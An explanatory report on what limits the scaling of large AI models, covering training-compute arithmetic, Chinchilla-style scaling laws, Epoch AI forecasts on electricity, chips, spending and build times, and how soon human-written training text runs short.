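# Bottlenecks to scaling large AI models, and which of them new science could relieve

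## What does scaling an AI model require?

Scaling an AI model means making it larger and training it on more data, which requires more computation. Much of the progress in language models since 2020 has come from scaling. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures the industry, estimates in its regularly updated *Trends in AI* that developers have increased the computation used to train leading models about fivefold each year over that period. Growth at that pace strains supplies of text, processors, memory, communication equipment and electricity, any of which can run short. Relieving these shortages may take a scientific discovery, a new factory or just a permit, and working out which requires some knowledge of what happens in a training run.

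### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word, and on average is a little shorter than an English word. The probabilities also depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. These start out random, so an untrained model's predictions are useless.

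During training, a program runs real text through the model and checks each prediction against the token that follows. The error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. In each gradient step, the program averages the loss over a batch of text, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that average (the list of these slopes is the gradient), and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla on batches of 1.5 million tokens at first and 3 million later. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore took roughly half a million to a million steps.

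Developers train models in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for graduate students. Pretraining is the next-token exercise just described, on trillions of tokens of filtered text, and it needs no human labelling. The resulting model continues text plausibly, but that is not yet what most users want, so developers fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions with good answers and adjust it towards the kind of answer people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning. In mathematics or programming, the model generates several answers to one problem, a checking program marks each right or wrong, and the gradient step makes the better answers more probable. This takes extra computation because the model has to generate its own training material.

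Actual recipes are more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other areas, then trained a single model to match them all.

Inference is running the finished model, whose parameters no longer change, to produce answers. The model generates one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again for the next one. Reasoning models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation and often gives a better result. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including this heavier use of inference, although more computation in pretraining still helps.

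### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the approximation that most people still use for the training compute of a pretraining run:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a prediction takes about 2N operations. Computing the gradient takes roughly twice as many, another 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for all D tokens.

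The approximation leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, because that computation depends on the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues judged the omission negligible when the text is much shorter than twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Chinchilla has a width of 8,192, so the threshold is about 98,000 tokens. Current models accept a million tokens, which is long enough for the omission to matter.

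By the same count, inference takes about 2N operations per token, a third as many as training. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, inference has used as much computation as training did.

### What the computation buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute. The version from Hoffmann and colleagues is

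L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss after pretraining. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from experiments.

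In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-fitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Because the exponents are so small, halving both penalties takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the data, and therefore nearly fifty times the training compute.

Because C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens when the compute budget is fixed. A model that is too large for the budget learns from too little text, while one that is too small lacks the capacity to use the text it is trained on. Training is compute-optimal when the budget is split between model size and tokens to give the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this split is about 20 tokens per parameter.

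Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², so for that budget N is the square root of 2 × 10²⁵ / 120, or about 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion parameters), and D is about 8 × 10¹² (8 trillion tokens). GPT-4's actual dimensions may differ. With the re-fitted constants, the predicted loss is 1.82 + 0.04 + 0.04, or about 1.90. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest models used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters.

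### Where the 20 comes from, and how practice has moved

Researchers have disagreed about the ratio. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that a tenfold increase in the computing budget should go mostly into size, with a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to training schedules. The step size normally shrinks during a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan's team left out the table that turns tokens into numbers, which Hoffmann's team included.

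Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their answer by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of compute as an older model called Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from one of the Chinchilla paper's charts and found that its published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. The fitting program had stopped too early, and a correct fit gave about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistencies of up to 15% in the reported model sizes, but the ratio still held.

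Both checks reanalyzed the 2022 training runs, so they support the original analysis of those runs but provide little evidence about today's models. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite work in which better data lowered the best ratio. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices in training and curve-fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. The general shape of the law seems reliable, but the exact ratio of 20 probably isn't.

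The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter applies to dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large recent models are sparse instead, with a design called mixture of experts. Each layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. To estimate compute for these models, researchers count only the active parameters, a shortcut that *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) calls widely adopted. The loss formula is harder to adapt. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) argues that dense laws do not apply to sparse models, because performance depends on five interacting quantities, including the number of active experts. Some research still uses the old ratio as a convention, such as the experiments in *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), which run at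 about 20 tokens per active parameter, but models meant for real use look quite different.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | all | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | all | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
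| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | about 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | about 2,460 |

With all parameters counted, V4-Pro's ratio is 21 and V4-Flash's is 113. V4-Pro's ratio is close to the old rule's, but this is probably a coincidence.

The main reason for such high ratios is inference. Compute-optimal training minimises the loss for a given training budget and ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. van Duijn and colleagues explain Llama 3 8B this way: its developer, Meta, overspent on training to get a small model that is cheap to serve. The size of the sacrifice can be estimated. For the same training compute, the 20:1 ratio gives a model of about 77 billion parameters, and the re-fitted formula puts its loss at 1.97, against 2.02 for the small one. In return for 0.05 of extra loss, every token served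 costs about a tenth as much. (The formula knows nothing about the quality of Meta's data, so this is only a rough guide.)

### The physical inputs

The first requirement is chips, which perform the FLOP. Suppose one chip sustains a round 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The example run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then take one chip about 1,600 years, or 25,000 chips 23 days. Analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. Epoch AI puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million.

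Scaling also requires more memory. At 16 bits each, the 400 billion parameters of the example fill 0.8 terabytes. Training needs more than this. The Chinchilla team kept a second copy of every parameter at 32 bits, which here would add 1.6 terabytes, not counting gradients. The processor also needs this data quickly, so much of it has to be in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Sparse models save computation but not memory, since every expert has to be available in case the router selects it.

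A large training run needs more memory and computation than any single chip can provide, so thousands of chips share the work. They need fast links because they have to combine their gradients at every step, and a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle. Larger batches spread the work over more chips, but beyond a critical batch size, adding more data to each batch brings sharply diminishing returns.

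Both the computing hardware and its cooling need electricity. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, about enough for a million American homes.

### Binding constraints, and a test for them

Scaling requires all of these inputs together. A data centre with 100,000 chips but only enough electricity for 60,000 can run 60,000, and buying more chips would not change that. Electricity is its binding constraint, the limit that stops growth first, and relieving any other limit has no immediate effect. Once the data centre has enough electricity, another input becomes the binding constraint.

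The loss behaves similarly. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls smoothly with model size, data or compute only while the other two are not holding it back. In the worked example, if the model stayed at 400 billion parameters, even unlimited text would lower the predicted loss only from 1.90 to 1.86. This constraint is softer than the one in the data centre, because a developer who is short of text can partly make up for it with a larger model, though that takes more computation. So a breakthrough can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which resource is the limit when it arrives and how easily developers can work around that limit.

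The other thing to ask about a limit is what it would take to lift it. The chapters that follow sort limits into three types:

- (a) **Limits that people already know how to lift by building.** A shortage of data-centre space is one. Companies can put up a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, by Epoch AI's estimate, and nobody has to discover anything first.
- (b) **Limits that a plausible finding could lift.** During inference a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and with long texts this store strains the memory. *DeepSeek-V4* reports a redesign of attention that cut it, at a million tokens, to 10% of what the company's previous model needed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) then reduced the part that has to stay in high-bandwidth memory to about a quarter of V4-Flash's. More findings of this kind seem likely enough.
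- (c) **Limits fixed by physics or mathematics.** E in the scaling law is an example. No number of parameters or tokens takes the average loss on a given kind of text below the unpredictability of the text itself.

The third type involves a real floor on prediction error, but the floor's height is an estimate (1.69 in the original fit, 1.82 in the corrected one) and is specific to one mix of text. The formula also does not show how capable a model would be if it reached that floor.

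## Which limit is expected to bind first?

In August 2024 Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. It judged electricity the limit most likely to bind first, followed by the supply of chips. Some of the inputs are now out of date, but the forecast is still a good place to start because it expresses four different limits in the same unit.

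### The 2024 forecast

For electricity and chips, the researchers estimated how much would exist in 2030, how much of it one developer could use for a single training run, and how much computation that would allow. They gave each uncertain quantity a range and sampled from the ranges at random to see how much the result could vary. They linked some of the samples so that, for instance, when chip production grew quickly, power capacity tended to grow quickly too, because they reasoned that the same investment boom would pay for both.

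The estimates depend mostly on a few assumptions. Training runs last two to nine months. A developer can put 10% to 40% of the available AI chips or AI data-centre power into one run. The central figure is 26%, which for electricity assumes a company that has a third of the total and uses 80% of its share for training. The amount of data is converted into training compute using the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

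| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | not a supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

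The token count covers text, images, video and repeated passes over the data, but not synthetic data. Latency, the delay while chips wait for one another's results, sets a minimum time for each gradient step, however many chips a developer owns.

The range for data is so wide partly because training compute grows with the square of the number of tokens. With C ≈ 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, compute is about 0.3D², so a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. The result also depends heavily on the assumed ratio of tokens to parameters. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, 400 trillion tokens would support a run of only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and data could easily bind before electricity.

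If text ran short, developers could go back to training on fewer tokens and accept models that cost more to serve, but it's not clear how far they could cut. Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that a very sparse model, with one parameter in 32 active, may need about 240 tokens per active parameter just to be compute-optimal. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion tokens.

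### What happens when the lowest ceiling rises

At middle estimates, electricity is the first limit on the largest training run, at 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, followed by chips at 9 × 10²⁹, data at about 3.5 × 10³⁰ and latency at about 1.7 × 10³¹. The chip figure is the study's median, and the others are the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The electricity figure assumes the run is spread across linked sites.

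If electricity were unlimited, the largest training run could grow 4.5-fold before chip supply limited it. That is about eleven months of growth at the recent pace of fivefold per year. If chips were also unlimited, growth could continue for about another ten months before data ran out.

A chip that needed half the energy per operation would double the electricity ceiling to 4 × 10²⁹, and developers could use all of the gain. A chip that needed a tenth of the energy would raise the electricity ceiling to 2 × 10³⁰, but the run could still reach only 9 × 10²⁹ unless factories also produced more computing power.

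The order of the limits is uncertain because their ranges overlap. At the low ends of the ranges, data limits scaling at 6 × 10²⁸, before chips do at 10²⁹.

### How the forecast has aged

The forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch AI expected production to grow 30% to 100% a year and new chips to become 44% faster each year, so that the computing power added each year would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold annually. According to Epoch AI's trend figures of November 2026, the computing power of chips sold per quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge of about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI reports some evidence that growth is slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

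The assumption that a company devotes 80% of its capacity to training looks less plausible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report for Google DeepMind, collected reported spending and energy figures that put inference at 60% to 80% of large developers' compute. Bengio and colleagues instead attribute most of AI companies' compute spending to research and development, but much of that presumably goes to experiments rather than the final training run. If a developer could spare only 20% to 40% of its capacity for training, the electricity and chip ceilings would fall to between a quarter and a half of their values in the table.

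Both reports nonetheless reach conclusions close to the 2024 answer. Epoch AI projected training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and concluded that none of data, power, chips or latency was clearly an obstacle before then. It was least certain about investment. Bengio and colleagues cite forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, and note that fivefold annual growth would mean an increase of about 3,000-fold by then.

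The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From that starting point, 125-fold growth gives 6 × 10²⁸ and 3,000-fold gives 1.5 × 10³⁰. The first is below all the middle ceilings, and the second is well above those for electricity and chips. So it matters a good deal whether the fivefold trend lasts. (The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, since Epoch AI wrote one of them and supplied data for the other.)

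To get from Grok 4 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the largest run has to grow 400-fold. How long that takes depends on which trend it follows:

| If the largest run grows as fast as | Growth per year | Years from July 2025 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| frontier training compute since 2020 | 5× | 3.7 | spring 2029 |
| the largest single data centre since 2024 | 3.3× | 5.0 | mid-2030 |
| computing power of chips sold since 2024 | 2.5× | 6.5 | early 2032 |
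| chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49× | 15 | mid-2040 |

The 3.3 figure comes from Epoch AI's finding that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. The last row shows what would happen if developers never raised their hardware budgets or trained for longer.

The 2.5 figure is for chip sales and is only a proxy here for the growth of the largest training run. A developer's largest run can grow faster than this if the developer buys a larger share of the chips or trains for longer, and more slowly if it uses more of its chips to serve customers.

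There is little evidence to show which of these rows the industry is on now. By November 2026 the fivefold trend would have taken the largest run to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the 2.5-fold trend to about 1.7 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the fivefold trend is fourfold to sixfold. In mid-2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and there appears to be no public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Open models don't fill the gap, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's published dimensions imply only about 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining.

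### Outgrowing the world's chip supply

If training compute grows fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the world's chips has to double every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a frontier run occupied only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted. Doubling from there, the share would reach 26%, the central assumption of the 2024 forecast, around the start of 2029. That is close to when the fivefold trend reaches 2 × 10²⁹, so the forecast and the trend are at least consistent. But the share couldn't keep doubling for much longer after that.

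Josh You makes a related argument about whole companies in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). He estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably at least 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three had 20% to 30% of the operating total. Including the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta, the share was probably still less than half. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things.

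OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because other users held most of the chips. In Josh You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year, reaching 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can't grow much faster than the total, however much they are willing to pay.

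The company figures are tentative. Epoch AI has since launched a regular series on the same five developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The world growth rate has also fallen slightly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. With 2.6 in place of 3, the two companies would go from 20% to 80% in a little over three years.

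A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would have taken all 16 million H100-equivalents in the upper estimate about a year, with each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Finishing the run in a few months on a quarter of the world's chips would require a stock more than ten times larger, which would take about three years to reach at 2.5-fold growth a year.

### Paying for it

Cheaper computation covers only a small part of this growth. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so fivefold annual growth in training compute requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold a year. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million and of a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion.

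Those are costs per run, but buying the hardware costs far more, and *Slowdown After 2028* bases its argument on that price. Nesov compares the roughly 100,000 H100s that trained frontier models in 2024, a system worth $4 billion to $5 billion, with a site in Abilene, Texas, that was due to hold 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips in 2026 at $22 billion to $28 billion. That is a 2.35-fold increase each year. If it continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

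Once budgets stop growing, training systems can grow only as fast as performance per dollar improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. They would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

Readers who replied to the essay mostly agreed that growth would slow, but disputed by how much. One expected growth of about 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, because factories would keep adding capacity and chips would keep improving. Another expected chipmakers to cut their large profit margins. Nesov answered that even a 60% fall in the cost of a whole system would be a one-time saving of about three years out of more than twenty.

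Nesov's 2028 figure now looks more reachable. Josh You, writing for Epoch AI, estimates that total spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. A $140 billion system would be about a seventh of that, though $770 billion would still be most of it. The commercial success that Nesov made a condition has also begun to appear, at least at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

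But $1 trillion is already almost 1% of world output, and the cloud companies leading the construction are spending most of their operating profits on it. If leading laboratories could not increase their share any further and still wanted fourfold growth, world spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year (4 divided by 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $7 trillion in 2029, or perhaps 7% of world output. Josh You considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

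He doesn't expect progress to stop when the spare share is gone. A constant budget still adds chips every year, and the chips still improve.

### Waiting for construction

Larger projects also take longer to turn money into computing power. According to Epoch AI, renting up to a few thousand chips takes almost no time, while buying tens of thousands, for up to $1 billion, takes about half a year. A data centre costing about $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, developers would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Very roughly, each tenfold increase in scale adds a year.

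Longer lead times slow growth because investors are likely to fund expansion in stages. Few would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once without knowing what it will earn. Most are more likely to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting products bring in, and then decide about the next one. As each round takes longer, growth slows even if investors approve every expansion. The essay starts from OpenAI's computing hardware in mid-2025, which was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer lead times delay it to around 2035.

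The essay's own counterexample is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, which took 122 days to build. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may learn to judge a model's likely earnings without waiting for its release. The authors accept that the effect could be smaller than they estimate, but they are confident about its direction.

So far, it's hard to see in the data. The largest site has kept doubling every seven months. The schedule for Meta's Hyperion project has apparently moved up as well. The lead-time essay forecast it for late 2029 or 2030, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI now expects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028. That would still be below the recent pace. The largest site had 1.5 million in November 2026, and doubling every seven months would bring the record to 6 million by January 2028. Some other site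 may be larger than Hyperion by then.

The delay applies to a developer's whole stock of chips rather than to its largest run. Epoch AI therefore thought training compute could keep growing fivefold for another one to two years, as developers moved more of their chips to training.

### Why runs can't just get longer

A developer that can't get more chips can train on the same ones for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of all scaling since 2018.

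The reason to stop a training run is that chips and training methods keep improving. To release a model on a particular date, a developer has to start a longer run earlier, with older chips and methods. A rival that starts later can overtake the developer.

In a simple version of this argument, a run of T years does an amount of useful training proportional to T × e^(−gT). The factor T is the gain from training longer, and e^(−gT) is the penalty for starting with older technology when technology improves at rate g. The product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. With these rates, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

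This is an economic limit, and faster research makes it tighter. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the same formula would put the longest sensible training run at less than six months. If efficiency only doubled each year, the longest run would be about a year. Allowing for this uncertainty, Epoch AI estimates a limit of 6 to 14 months. On the current trend, training times would reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. Once runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless something else made up the difference.

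Developers may already have stopped lengthening their training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training has settled at around two months. If so, developers could still train for up to about four times as long, but they can make that increase only once, and it is equal to less than a year of growth at the recent rate.

### Will growth slow?

People who expect growth to continue rely mainly on how long it has lasted. Epoch AI notes that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that someone extrapolating in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well. The trend continued through the arrival of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and by 2025 companies had spending plans that would sustain it until 2028. If one site can't get enough power, developers can also spread a run over several. The possible reward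 is also very large, since Epoch AI calculates that doubling output on half of all remote-work tasks could raise GDP by 7% to 10%.

Those who expect a slowdown point to the sources of past growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, about 1.6-fold from more chips and 1.6-fold from better ones, while hardware costs nearly doubled every year. Training runs also grew 1.4-fold longer each year, which brings the total to 3.5-fold. The rest of the fivefold growth must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from number formats with fewer bits or from keeping the chips busier. Several of these sources can run out, since runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely and no company can have more chips than exist in the world.

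The long trend is good evidence that developers find ways around individual shortages, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a company's share of world compute stops growing, because this hasn't happened yet. The two sides are also closer than they sound, since Epoch AI makes its case only as far as 2030, while Nesov expects a slowdown to begin around 2028 or 2029 and Josh You expects one within a few years of 2026.

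Whether growth lasts until 2030 probably depends more on revenue than on any of the four limits in the 2024 forecast. Bengio and colleagues note that many businesses are struggling to adopt AI successfully, and that companies may cut their investment sharply if the revenue doesn't come. They consider it plausible that progress in AI capabilities will stall, speed up or do anything in between by 2030, and find little agreement among experts about which is most likely. But in the first months of 2026, customers wanted more computing power than they could get, and Josh You reports for Epoch AI that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

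## How soon will human-written text run short, and how far can it be stretched?

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written and put online. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that this stock grows by 0% to 10% a year, while the training sets drawn from it have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The paper's 2024 revision is the best-known forecast of when training sets will use up the stock. Epoch AI summarises the result as about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Its 80% interval for when developers will be using all of them is 2026 to 2032.

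### Where the 300 trillion comes from

The researchers started with Google's index, which they estimated at 250 billion pages (95% interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds a little over 400 trillion tokens. When they accounted for the uncertainty in each number, their median estimate was 510 trillion.

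Much of this text is poor training material. In one experiment, models did best when researchers removed duplicates from web text and then threw away half of what remained. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from results like this that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The middle of that range leaves roughly 100 trillion tokens.

They then multiplied by a factor of up to five, because a model can train on the same text several times and keep learning from it. The 300 trillion tokens are therefore about 100 trillion different ones, each counted around three times. Multiplying the 300 trillion again to allow for repetition would count the repetition twice.

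The amount of usable text depends partly on what people know how to do with it. The original 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024 was wrong. It put the stock at only 10 trillion tokens, based on the assumption that about half of the text had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By then other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and that repeating text in training did little harm, which raised it again.

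The 2024 revision estimates a median date of 2028 for using all the text. Disclosed training sets have grown more slowly than the trend assumed in that estimate. Between Llama 3 in 2024 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, training tokens rose from 15 to 33 trillion, or about 1.5-fold a year. At that pace, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens around 2031. If they grew 2.4-fold a year, they would get there around the end of 2028. Two open models are weak evidence, though, and the developers of the largest closed models don't publish these figures.

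### How much text a large run would need

Electricity supply was expected to allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a model with 41 trillion parameters trained on 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the usable stock of human-written text. For a fixed amount of compute, the number of training tokens grows with the square root of the tokens-per-parameter ratio, so small models trained for longer and sparse models, which both use higher ratios, need more tokens.

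| Tokens per active parameter | Where the ratio comes from | Tokens for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Run that uses up 300 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | compute-optimal dense model | 820 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| 100 | smaller dense model, trained for longer | 1,800 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 240 | Nesov's estimate for a very sparse model | 2,800 trillion | 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 670 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,700 trillion | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

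The last row is hard to reconcile with the size of current frontier models. Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and a run less than twice as large would exhaust the stock at DeepSeek's ratio. Presumably developers train the largest models at lower ratios, or spend much of the compute on reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock by 2025 if they trained at a hundred times the compute-optimal ratio, and by 2027 at five times. There is no public evidence that anyone trained on 300 trillion tokens in 2025.

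A developer who has run out of text can still add parameters, but the gains level off because the data term in the scaling law stays the same. Epoch AI estimates that the total gain can't exceed roughly what compute-optimal training would achieve with 100 times more compute. Even below that limit, under the re-fitted constants, a developer with 300 trillion tokens would need about 700 times the compute to get an improvement that normally takes 50 times.

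### Images, video and private messages

The August 2024 forecast ranked data behind electricity and chips as a constraint, but it counted images and video as well as text. With text alone, a compute-optimal run would run out of data at about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, well before electricity limited it. The order of the limits therefore depends on how well other material can substitute for text.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and of video at 1,350 trillion, assuming that an image or a second of video is worth about 30 tokens of text. That corresponds to ten trillion images and 1.4 million years of video. Adding both to the raw text would roughly quadruple the supply. With training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay the shortage by less than two years.

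The rate of 30 tokens is only an assumption, and a model learning to write might get much less from a second of video. As some evidence of transfer, the researchers cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and other kinds of data improved learning from both, but nobody yet knows how many hours of video would replace a book. Audio has a clearer upper limit when transcribed. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about three tokens a second, so even if someone talked throughout those 1.4 million years of video, the transcripts would total around 140 trillion tokens before filtering.

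Private text is a larger reserve. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and using both would delay the point when text runs out by about a year and a half. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect private text to be used at scale. The people who wrote it didn't agree to its use in training, its quality is probably lower than that of web pages, and competing companies each own part of it.

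Developers could also pay for new writing. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers considered this uneconomical in 2024. The sum is less outlandish now that AI spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, but it would still buy less than one year's growth in training data. Paying experts to write about subjects where good text is scarce makes more sense.

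### Reading the same text again

Before 2023 most developers of large language models used each piece of text once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what repetition is worth by training more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. They fitted this formula:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. D′ replaces D in the scaling law. The constant R\* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and the researchers estimated from their experiments that it is about 15.

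Four passes (R = 3) over the 100 trillion tokens of good web text process 400 trillion tokens and are worth 372 trillion fresh ones, so little is lost. Sixteen passes process 1,600 trillion but are worth only about 1,050 trillion. More passes never raise the value above 1,600 trillion, because the exponential term goes to zero and D′ approaches 16U.

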